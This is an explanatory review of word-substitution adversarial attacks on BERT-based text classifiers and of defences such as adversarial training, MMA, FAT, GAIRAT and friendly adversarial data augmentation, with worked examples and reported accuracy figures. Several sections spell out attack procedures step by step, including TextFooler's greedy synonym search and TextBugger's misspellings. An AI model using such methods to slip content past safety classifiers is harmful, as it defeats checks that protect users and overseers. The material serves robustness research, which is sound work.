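# Perturbing text up to a classifier's decision boundary without crossing it: effects on accuracy and robustness

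## Text classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or a topic for a news story. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of examples. For many of these classifiers, researchers start with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, and train it further on labelled examples of the task.

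Such a classifier can do well on ordinary text and still fail when someone swaps a single word. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives the example of a BERT-based sentiment classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. Researchers call the second sentence an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier changes its label but a person would not.

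One remedy is to add such texts to the training set with their original labels. The result depends heavily on how far the texts are altered. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported that a model trained only on sentences altered until they fooled a classifier was about 15% accurate on ordinary sentences, compared with about 93% for a model whose training sentences were altered to one word short of that point.

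### Scores, ties and distances

A classifier with K classes is a function that turns an input x into K numbers, one score per class. The scores also go by the name of logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Suppose a news classifier gives a story 4.1 for World, 2.6 for Business and 0.3 for Sports, and World is correct. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, take the highest wrong-class score and subtract the score of the correct class y:

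$$m(x,y)=\max_{j\neq y} f^{j}(x)-f^{y}(x)$$

This quantity is the logit margin. For the news story it is 2.6 − 4.1 = −1.5. The margin is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, so the two highest scores tie and a small change can alter the prediction. Many authors subtract the other way round, so that a positive margin means a correct answer, but this leaves the boundary in the same place. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) all use this reversed convention.

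The word "margin" on its own means a distance. For an input that the classifier gets right, it is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier wrong, which Ding and colleagues write as

$$d(x,y)=\min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta,y)\geq 0$$

The double bars stand for the length of the change, which can be measured in different ways. Two common choices for images are the straight-line distance and the largest change to any single pixel value. A margin is therefore meaningful only if the distance measure is stated.

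The logit margin is the gap between a network's top two scores, while the margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger margin. For example, if one classifier's logit margin is 4 and shrinks by 8 for each unit of distance, the boundary is half a unit away. If another's is only 1 but shrinks by 0.5 per unit, the boundary is two units away, so the first classifier is easier to fool even though it looks more confident. A logit margin guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary only when there is a known limit on how fast the scores can change, called a Lipschitz constant. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* describes a training method built on this limit.

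### Why text moves in jumps

The brightness of a pixel can change by any fraction, so an experimenter can move an image towards the decision boundary and stop at any point. Ding and colleagues first attack an image, then search by repeated halving along the line through the original and attacked versions until they find the point where the logit margin is zero.

Text changes by whole words or letters, so nobody can finely tune how far each edit moves it relative to a classifier's decision boundary. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) measured these movements. Their classifier condenses a whole text into one vector (a list of numbers) before it computes class scores, and they tracked the distance from that vector to the boundary after each word replacement. In one positive film review, replacing "great" with "smashing"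 cut the distance from 1.56 to 0.01 and the probability of the correct class from 96.37% to 50.12%. Replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" then moved the review across the boundary, to −0.79, where the minus sign marks the wrong side. Another review crossed after one replacement, "tedious" with "wordy", which changed the distance from 2.45 to −1.89. The first review therefore had a version almost exactly on the boundary, while the second review's last version before crossing was the original text, well inside its own class.

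Text also differs from images in how noticeable small changes are. A viewer can miss a tiny change to every pixel, but Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) observe in *TextBugger* that readers usually notice a small change to a text, and that replacing one word may drastically alter a sentence's meaning. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from distance alone whether an altered text still deserves its label.

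There is, however, a continuous space inside the classifier. The simplest numerical form of a word is a "one-hot" vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, all of them zero except a single 1, so no small change can turn one such vector into another. The network's first step is to replace each word with its embedding, a much shorter vector whose entries can take any value. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed the embeddings rather than the words. Their model of film reviews used embeddings with 256 entries per word. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because a network could otherwise learn embeddings so large that any perturbation of fixed length would be negligible.

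A shifted embedding matches no word, so an attacker who can only type text cannot produce it. For that reason, Miyato and colleagues presented their method not as a defence but as regularisation, a way of steadying a classifier during training so that it does better on new text. Later researchers did use embedding perturbations as a defence against word swaps. Their classifiers were trained on changes to embeddings but attacked with changes to words, and a large margin in embedding distance may not be a large margin in the number of words changed.

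### Word-substitution attacks

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until the classifier errs. Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced the best-known one, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). They built it for the case where the attacker cannot see inside the classifier and can only submit texts and read the scores.

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls. Rank the words by this fall, and leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
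2. Take the highest-ranked word and look up its 50 nearest neighbours among word vectors designed for finding synonyms, keeping only neighbours above a set similarity.
3. Throw out candidates that are a different part of speech. Throw out those, too, that move the meaning of the whole sentence too far, as scored by a separate model that compares sentences.
4. Submit the text with each remaining candidate in place. If no candidate changes the prediction, keep the one that lowers the correct class's score the most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.
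5. If any candidate does change the prediction, keep the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stop.

The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the classifier's prediction changes. The search is greedy, so it never undoes an earlier choice. A different combination of substitutions might have fooled the classifier with fewer changes, so the number of words replaced is an upper limit on the margin counted in words. Because TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, the last substitution in a successful attack is the one that crosses the boundary, and the classifier still labels the version from one step earlier correctly.

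The attack works very well against undefended models. On film reviews averaging 215 words, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. On review sentences averaging 20 words, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% but changed 16.7% of the words. The attack has more words to choose from in long texts, but it needs more queries to the classifier (1,134 for the film reviews and 166 for the review sentences).

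Morris and colleagues break every attack on text into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating changes and a search method. TextFooler and two other common attacks, TextBugger and BAE, have the same goal, to make the classifier choose any wrong class, and similar search methods, which work greedily through a ranked list of words. They differ mainly in how they generate changes.

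TextBugger attacks classifiers mostly by misspelling words. Li and colleagues reasoned that a classifier with a fixed dictionary treats a misspelt word as unknown, while a person can still read it. For "foolish", the attack can insert a space ("f oolish"), drop a letter ("folish"), swap two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh"), substitute a lookalike character ("fo0lish") or replace the whole word with another, such as "silly". For each word, it picks the option that most lowers the correct class's score. When it has no access to the classifier's internals, it ranks a document's sentences before ranking the words within them.

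In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) mask a word and use BERT to suggest replacements from context. Some versions of the attack also insert new words beside existing ones. They argue that fixed synonym lists ignore the surrounding sentence. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", a list might offer "broke", although "terrible" would fit. But a word that fits the context can still change the meaning. For the last word of "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad", which is fluent but reverses the meaning. BAE therefore filters all candidates by sentence similarity and also checks the part of speech of replacements.

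### Training on attacked text

The simplest defence is adversarial data augmentation (ADA). A researcher attacks an existing classifier, the source model, and collects the perturbed texts that crossed its boundary. The researcher then adds these texts to the training set with their original labels and trains a new model as usual. The added texts stay fixed during training, so they target the source model's weak points, and the new model's boundary may lie elsewhere.

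Adversarial training regenerates the perturbed inputs against the model as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard statement of its aim:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the source of examples, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part is an attack, which finds the perturbation no longer than ε that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which chooses parameters that keep the average loss low under those perturbations. In practice the program alternates between the two, attacking a batch of examples, updating the parameters on the attacked versions, and then attacking the next batch using the updated model.

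For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate it with the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a cheap version for images, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient method (FGM) that Miyato and colleagues applied to word embeddings also takes one step, but it follows the gradient g itself, scaled to length ε:

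$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

A perturbation's direction matters more than its size. When Miyato and colleagues replaced adversarial perturbations with random noise of comparable scale, every adversarial variant beat every random one on film reviews. They attribute this to the fact that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss.

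Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. After each step of size α, it recomputes the gradient, and if the perturbation has grown longer than ε, it projects the point back to the edge of the permitted region. PGD with K steps is called PGD-K. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack relying on gradients alone will rarely do much better. Each step needs another backward pass through the network, so more steps take more computing time.

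Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, classify data augmentation as a form of adversarial training, whereas Zhu and colleagues distinguish the two. Regenerating the inputs does not require gradients. For example, the software of Morris and colleagues can rerun a word-substitution attack every few rounds of training and replace the training texts with new ones.

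### Accuracy before and after an attack

Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 test texts correctly. An attack targets only those 920, since the other 80 are already misclassified, and the classifier still labels 330 of them correctly afterwards. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts classified correctly, is 92%. Robust accuracy, the share of all 1,000 texts still classified correctly after the attack, is 33%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel, here 590 of 920, or 64%. This rate excludes the other 80 texts so that the classifier's ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks.

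These invented counts are close to real ones. Zhu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.4% for a BERT classifier with no defence. Under TextFooler, its robust accuracy is 32.8% and the attack's success rate is 64.1%. Its robust accuracy is 38.5% under TextBugger and 39.8% under BAE. Robust accuracy always depends on the attack used and the limits set on it.

Those figures come from SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It has 67,349 training texts, averaging 17 words. The organisers of the benchmark that distributes SST-2 withhold the test labels, so Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on the 872 sentences of its development set. Their other dataset, IMDb, has 25,000 full-length film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, split evenly between positive and negative. The average review is 200 to 260 words long, depending on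 how researchers split and shorten the text. Because of this difference in length, Zhu and colleagues let the attacks change at most 15% of the words on SST-2 and 10% on IMDb. That is about two words in an average SST-2 text and about twenty in an average IMDb review.

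## Stopping just before, on, or just past the boundary

Image researchers who perturb training examples towards a decision boundary have mostly stopped on it or just past it, while Zhu and colleagues, working with text, stop just before it. Their method is easy to confuse with the best-known image method because the examples in both are called "friendly", although they are meant to fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

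### A linear example

Suppose a classifier sorts points in a plane into two classes, A and B, using a single score:

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b,\qquad w=(3,4),\quad b=-5$$

A linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 predicts A when the score is positive and B when it is negative, so its boundary is the line where the score is zero. The point x = (3, 1) belongs to A and has a score of 3×3 + 4×1 − 5 = 8. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weight vector w = (3, 4), dropping by the length of w, √(3² + 4²) = 5, for each unit of distance. The boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 units away, and this distance is the point's margin.

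In the table, an attacker moves the point in that direction in steps of 0.5. The last column gives the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−s), which training would try to reduce if the point kept its label A.

| Stopping point | Distance moved | Position relative to the boundary | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original point | 0 | 1.6 short | 8 | 0.0003 |
| Three steps | 1.5 | 0.1 short | 0.5 | 0.47 |
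| Exactly on the boundary | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Four steps | 2.0 | 0.4 past | −2 | 2.13 |
| Ten steps | 5.0 | 3.4 past | −17 | 17.00 |

The original point has almost no loss, so training on it barely changes the classifier. After three steps the classifier still predicts A, but the loss is more than a thousand times higher. A fourth step crosses the boundary, and the prediction no longer matches the label. After ten steps the point is far inside the region classified as B. If real examples of B lie there too, the classifier may have to misclassify some of them to fit the label A.

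Researchers stop on the boundary to measure each example's margin and enlarge it. They stop just past it to train on examples that the classifier gets only slightly wrong. Zhu and colleagues stop just before it to get difficult training texts that the source model still labels correctly. A neural network's boundary is curved and no simple formula gives the distance to it, so in each case a program has to search for the stopping point.

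### On the boundary: max-margin adversarial training

Standard adversarial training gives every image the same perturbation limit ε. Ding and colleagues argue that one limit is unlikely to suit all images, since some start much nearer to the boundary than others. Their max-margin adversarial (MMA) training instead perturbs each image by its own margin, just far enough to reach the boundary. They call this the "shortest successful perturbation", or δ*.

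They approximate δ* by running PGD and then doing a binary search along the direction of its perturbation. The search covers lengths from zero to that of PGD's perturbation if PGD fooled the classifier, and from that length to a preset maximum if it didn't. In later rounds of training, PGD's perturbation limit for each image is the length found by the previous search for that image.

In the linear example, the search might start from the four-step perturbation, which has length 2. Halfway, at length 1, the score is 3, so the boundary lies between 1 and 2. The score is 0.5 at length 1.5, −0.75 at 1.75 and −0.125 at 1.625, and the search closes in on 1.6. For a neural network, PGD may not find the shortest route to the boundary, so the search can overestimate the margin.

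Training then lowers the loss at the boundary point, which enlarges the margin. For example, the boundary point nearest to (3, 1) is (2.04, −0.28). If a training step raises b from −5 to −4, the score there rises from 0 to 1, so the classifier now gets that point right. The boundary has moved away from (3, 1), whose score is now 9 and whose margin has grown from 1.6 to 9/5 = 1.8. Ding and colleagues proved that, in general, gradient descent on the logit margin at δ* increases the margin with a suitable step size.

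Xu and colleagues later gave a formula for how fast the margin grows. Let x̂ be the nearest boundary point, φ the logit margin with its sign reversed (so that positive means correct), and θ the model's parameters. For straight-line distance, the formula is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, d(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\varphi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_{x}\,\varphi(\hat{x})\|_2}$$

The numerator is how much a parameter change affects the score at the boundary, and the denominator is how steep the score is there. In the linear example, raising b by 1 raises the score by 1, the steepness is 5, and the margin grows by 1/5 = 0.2. If the steepness were 0.5, the same change in score would move the boundary by 2. Xu and colleagues point out that MMA training treats this scaling factor as a constant and so does not properly follow the margin's gradient.

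MMA training leaves out the boundary point of any image whose margin exceeds a cap, and it trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way. Ding and colleagues also added a loss term on clean images. Without this extra term, the loss changed so little around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

They used the same reasoning to analyse standard adversarial training with a fixed radius ε. This training increases the distance from an image at which the loss reaches a certain level, namely the worst loss inside the radius. If ε equals the image's margin, that distance is the margin, so training maximises the margin. If ε is smaller, the distance is shorter than the margin, so training maximises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the distance is longer than the margin, so training maximises an upper bound, which doesn't guarantee a larger margin.

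This can go wrong with the linear classifier. With a radius of 5, the worst score within reach of (3, 1) is −17. If training changes the classifier to w = (2.4, 3.2) and b = −5.4, the worst score improves to −15. But the score at (3, 1) drops to 5 and falls by 4 per unit of distance toward the boundary, so the margin shrinks from 1.6 to 1.25.

Ding and colleagues tested MMA training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They counted an image as robust only if it survived 320 PGD attacks, most of them generated against other models. The averages below cover accuracy on clean images and at eight attack sizes from 4/255 to 32/255. These sizes are fractions of the brightness range, so an attack of size 8/255 can change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. TRADES is a competing method with an adjustable balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

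| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 27.27% |
| Fixed radius, 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 28.28% |
| Fixed radius, 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.95% |
| Radius growing to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 26.53% |
| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 29.39% |
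| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 30.46% |

MMA training nearly matched the clean accuracy of the model trained at 8/255 and withstood large perturbations better, although TRADES had a higher average. The model trained at a fixed radius of 24/255 did no better than guessing, but the model learned when Ding and colleagues increased the radius from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 rounds of training. This fits their analysis, since a small radius at the start is less likely to exceed the margins.

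They tracked the margins of 500 training images in a separate experiment that used straight-line distance. By the end of training with a fixed radius, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA training. Training with a fixed radius had mostly widened the margins of images that were already easy.

### Just past the boundary: friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, kept a fixed radius but changed which point inside it the model trains on. Standard adversarial training looks for the point with the highest loss. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) looks for the point with the lowest loss among those that the classifier gets wrong by a set amount ρ:

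$$\tilde{x}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\leq\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f(x'),y)-\min_{j}L(f(x'),j)\geq\rho$$

L(f(x′), j) is the classifier's loss if j were the correct label, so it is lowest for the class that the classifier favours. The constraint therefore requires some wrong class to have a loss at least ρ lower than that of the correct class. This makes ρ a confidence margin, not a distance. In the linear example, the difference between the two losses is −s, so with ρ = 2 the solution is a point with a score of −2, which is also where four steps landed.

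The researchers approximate this objective by stopping PGD early. Their algorithm, PGD-K-τ, takes at most K steps and allows τ extra steps after the classifier first errs:

1. Start from the clean image, sometimes with a little random noise.
2. If no steps remain (K = 0), return the current image.
3. Classify the current image. If the prediction is wrong and τ = 0, return the image.
4. If the prediction is wrong and τ is above zero, subtract 1 from τ.
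5. Take one step of size α that raises the loss, and project the image back into the permitted radius if it has left it.
6. Subtract 1 from K and go back to line 2.

With K = 10 and τ = 0, the linear point would stop after four steps, 0.4 past the boundary. With τ = 1, it would stop after five steps, 0.9 past the boundary. With τ = 10, it would take all ten steps, as in ordinary PGD. The product of τ and α therefore has the same role as ρ.

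PGD does not always push a point across the boundary. If the radius in the linear example were 1.5, the point could never get closer than 0.1 to the boundary, and line 2 would eventually return it still correctly classified. FAT then trains on this point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues intend this, because they want a low loss only where the classifier errs and the highest loss available where it stays correct. They found that PGD needed more and more steps to fool the model as training went on, so the share of images that never cross the boundary probably grows too.

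They argue for stopping early because of what they call "cross-over mixture". An attack that runs all its steps can move an image of one class deep into the region where clean images of another class lie. The model must then learn different labels for similar inputs, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. To illustrate this, they trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The clean images formed separate groups. The groups overlapped heavily after 20 full steps of PGD, but much less when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

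They also trained models with increasingly large radii. Standard adversarial training failed on CIFAR-10 once the radius exceeded about 0.06, or 15/255, while FAT kept working at larger radii. With τ = 3, however, FAT's performance also dropped beyond 0.09. The explanation predicts this, since three extra steps carry images farther past the boundary.

These experiments show that mixture and poor training occur together, but they do not isolate the cause. Ding and colleagues' growing-radius model learned, even though its perturbations ended up as large as those of the model that failed. The timing of large perturbations therefore matters as well as their size. FAT changes both size and timing, because it stops near the boundary and needs more steps to reach it as the model improves.

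The published gains were mainly in clean accuracy. TRADES, with its balance parameter β set to 6, had a published clean accuracy of 84.92% and an accuracy of 56.61% under PGD-20. The friendly version scored 86.60% and 55.98%. Applied to standard adversarial training, FAT raised clean accuracy from 87.30% to 89.34% and robust accuracy from 45.80% to 46.13%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers. In their own tests of τ, clean accuracy kept falling as τ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps.

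### Weighting images by their distance

Early stopping gives every perturbed image equal weight. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) argued that a network has too little capacity to fit all of these images, so training should focus on those near the boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, still trains on the highest-loss perturbation that PGD finds but multiplies each image's loss by a weight.

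The weight depends on κ, the number of PGD steps that start with the image still correctly classified. One of their formulas makes it proportional to

$$1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)$$

where λ is an adjustable constant. The linear point, which crosses on its fourth step, has κ = 4. With K = 10 and λ = 0, its weight is 88% of that of a point the classifier already gets wrong. A point that withstands all ten steps gets almost no weight.

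On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. They compared each method at its best point during training. The gain in robustness depended on the attack, but under PGD-20 it looked much larger than FAT's.

### Results under stronger attacks

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, so a model with an uninformative gradient can appear robust even when adversarial examples lie nearby. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found this problem in GAIRAT. They multiplied the model's scores by 10 while computing the attack, which changes the loss and its gradient but not the predicted class. Accuracy fell from the reported 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against a model from standard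 adversarial training. Ordinary PGD with 200 steps had not revealed GAIRAT's weakness.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same tendency in GAIRAT and in MAIL, a method that weights images by their logit margins. It suggests that this happens because researchers had tended to design earlier methods to resist PGD, as stronger standard tests were still new.

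The main such test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third searches for the nearest boundary point, and the fourth makes random changes without using gradients.

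AutoAttack cut MMA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%. The attack's choice of loss made a large difference. The version of PGD with the usual loss left 50.12% of images correctly classified, while the version with a scale-independent loss left 41.74%. For Mądry and colleagues' standard model, the two figures were almost equal, at 44.75% and 44.28%. That model kept 44.04% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, more than MMA, which had appeared to be the more robust of the two.

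Xu and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same network, choosing each method's settings for the best robustness at 8/255. DyART is their own method.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 38.16% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% |

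MMA and GAIRAT, which adapt training to each image's distance from the boundary, both did much worse than standard adversarial training. GAIRAT had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness. Hitaj and colleagues report that an earlier GAIRAT model reached 59% under AutoAttack, but it was trained with additional images. Croce and Hein had already measured 59.53% for a model that used additional images without GAIRAT's weights. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who proposed GAIRAT, acknowledge that it does not defend equally well against all attacks.

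FAT's robustness also looks weaker in a stricter comparison. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested plain FAT, without TRADES, using PGD+, an attack that makes five random starts of 40 steps each. At the end of training, FAT and standard adversarial training were almost equally robust, at 45.80% and 46.08%. But standard adversarial training had been more robust earlier, before it overfitted its training images. With each method at its best point, FAT scored 46.14% and standard adversarial training 51.28%. The original FAT paper had compared only the final models. FAT still had higher clean accuracy, at 89.16% against 86.92%.

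Training on boundary points can still work. DyART trains on the nearest boundary points, as MMA does, but it uses the full margin gradient and penalises small margins most heavily. Xu and colleagues designed it after examining single updates of standard adversarial training on two partly trained models. For about 29% of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the update moved the boundary closer. DyART reduced this problem, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.5 points higher than that of standard adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy.

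*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) added parts of DyART to a simpler loss to see which ones matter. The simpler loss estimates each margin from the slope at the clean image. The best variant scored 49.26% under an improved PGD attack but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. DyART scored 33.24% under AutoAttack, although its clean accuracy was only 72.81%. Replacing the simple margin estimate with a more accurate search for the boundary lowered accuracy under the improved PGD attack from 14.29% to 5.40%. The paper attributes DyART's advantage to its more accurate margin gradient. It did not test different perturbation sizes for different images, but its results give reason to doubt that measuring distances more precisely is enough to make a model robust.

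Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, varied the perturbation size and got better results than GAIRAT or MMA. They leave misclassified images unperturbed and sort the rest into three groups by estimated margin. The perturbation limit for the 40% of images nearest the boundary is the largest margin in that group, so nearly all of them can cross. The limit is the group's average margin for the next 30% and the group's smallest margin for the farthest 30%, so images in the farthest group should stop on the boundary or short of it. In practice, the researchers used limits of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255, and saved time by sorting images by their highest score instead of their margin.

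Under AutoAttack, this method scored 48.49% on CIFAR-10, about the same as TRADES at 48.33%, but its accuracy on clean images was higher (85.32% against 81.57%). On SVHN, another image dataset, it was less robust than TRADES (52.13% against 53.44%) but more accurate on clean images (93.45% against 91.25%). Besides varying the perturbation size, Liang and colleagues changed the loss and trained the model to match the scores of a second, mildly robust model. When they went back to a uniform limit but kept their other changes, robustness declined, which suggests that the varied limits contributed to it.

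Another option is to create more training images near the boundary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training*, observe that fewer training images remain easy to attack as a model improves. Their method, CODA, uses information from each round of training to generate new images close to the boundary in the next round. They report that it improves robustness across several datasets and forms of adversarial training. Like the text method, CODA adds near-boundary examples to the training data, but it generates new ones as the model changes.

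### Just before the boundary: friendly text

Zhu and colleagues define a friendly adversarial example as an attacked text with its last changed word restored, so that the source model classifies it correctly again. They note that this differs from the 2020 definition for images. In the linear example, it corresponds to taking four steps and undoing the fourth, which leaves the point 0.1 short of the boundary.

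FAT also trains on some images that have not crossed the boundary, but these are images on which the attack failed, and the boundary may still be far away. A friendly text comes from a successful attack, so changing a single known word is enough to move it across the boundary.

Changing one word can still move a text a long way in the source model's internal space, as Meng and Wattenhofer's film reviews showed. "Just before the boundary" therefore means one substitution away from crossing it, not a fixed small distance.

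MMA and FAT also search for new examples as the model trains, so the examples follow the decision boundary as it moves. Friendly texts, like the texts in ADA that cross the boundary, stay fixed during training.

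## Making friendly adversarial text by restoring the last word

To make friendly texts, Zhu and colleagues run a word-substitution attack on the source model and undo its last change, a procedure they call friendly adversarial data augmentation (FADA). It takes almost no computation beyond the attack itself, but how close its texts lie to the decision boundary depends on the substitutions the attack made to get there.

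### The algorithm

FADA takes a text, its correct label, a source model and an attack.

1. Set the output to the unaltered text and the record of the last change to "none".
2. Run the attack on the source model. It returns the attacked text, the position of the last word it changed and the word that originally stood there.
3. If the attack changed no word, return the unaltered text.
4. Otherwise, put the original word back in its position and return the result.

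The method then adds the friendly text to the training set with its original label, on the assumption that the remaining substitutions have not changed its meaning. The published pseudocode calls the stored word "the last modified word", which must mean the word before the attack, since restoring the substitute would change nothing.

Zhu and colleagues ran the attack once per dataset using Morris and colleagues' TextAttack software, but do not say which attack generated their training texts. TextAttack offered 16 attacks at its release, and FADA is not suited to all of them.

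In this invented example, a source model gives the review "A touching story with brilliant acting and a satisfying ending" a 0.97 probability of being positive, which is the correct label. An attack replaces one word at a time. The last column shows the source model's loss on the correct label, −ln p.

| Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | Positive | 0.03 |
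| "brilliant" → "dazzling" | 0.81 | Positive | 0.21 |
| "touching" → "poignant" | 0.58 | Positive | 0.54 |
| "satisfying" → "gratifying" | 0.41 | Negative | 0.89 |

With two classes, the boundary is at a probability of 0.5, so the third replacement crosses it. ADA keeps the fully attacked text, "A poignant story with dazzling acting and a gratifying ending". FADA restores "satisfying", which gives "A poignant story with dazzling acting and a satisfying ending". Both texts are labeled "positive". The source model classifies the friendly text correctly, but its loss is about 18 times as high as on the original review.

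### When restoration is certain to work

Restoring "satisfying" recreates a text that the attack had already submitted to the source model, which labelled it positive. The restored text is therefore sure to be on the correct side. In general, this holds if the attack meets three conditions:

- It changes only one word between one check of the prediction and the next.
- It stops at the first wrong prediction.
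- It never changes the same word twice.

The third condition matters when an attack replaces the same word more than once. Suppose an attack replaced "brilliant" with "dazzling" early on and later crossed the boundary by replacing "dazzling" with "flashy". Restoring "brilliant" instead of "dazzling" would produce a text that the source model may never have classified.

TextFooler meets all three conditions because it goes through its ranked list of words once and stops when the prediction changes. Morris and colleagues' software also has a rule against changing a word twice. The search does not have to be greedy. Beam search, which keeps several partly altered versions and changes one more word in each, also works if it stops as soon as one version changes the prediction.

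FADA also assumes that the attacked text has as many words as the original. To undo one of BAE's insertions or TextBugger's splits, a program would have to delete the inserted word or rejoin the two halves.

Genetic searches do not meet the first condition. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that keeps 60 altered versions of a text. If none fools the classifier, the attack combines pairs of them, taking each word at random from one version or the other. It then replaces one more word in each new version before checking whether any has crossed the decision boundary.

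Suppose one parent of the invented review contains "dazzling" and "poignant" and the other contains "gratifying". A child that inherits all three words has a probability of 0.41 and has already crossed the decision boundary. If the program then replaces "story" with "tale", the probability might fall to 0.36. Restoring "story" brings it back to 0.41, and the text is still misclassified.

Particle-swarm search has a similar problem. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) move a group of altered texts towards the best versions found so far. Each word changes with a certain probability, so several can change before the next check. There may be no single last word to restore, and restoring any one of the changed words may not bring the text back across the decision boundary.

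FADA does not check the source model's prediction after restoring the word. One extra query would catch any text that is still misclassified, and the program could then restore more words until the prediction was correct.

### Crossings that take only one word

If the first replacement crosses the boundary, undoing it restores the original text, so FADA adds only a duplicate to the training set.

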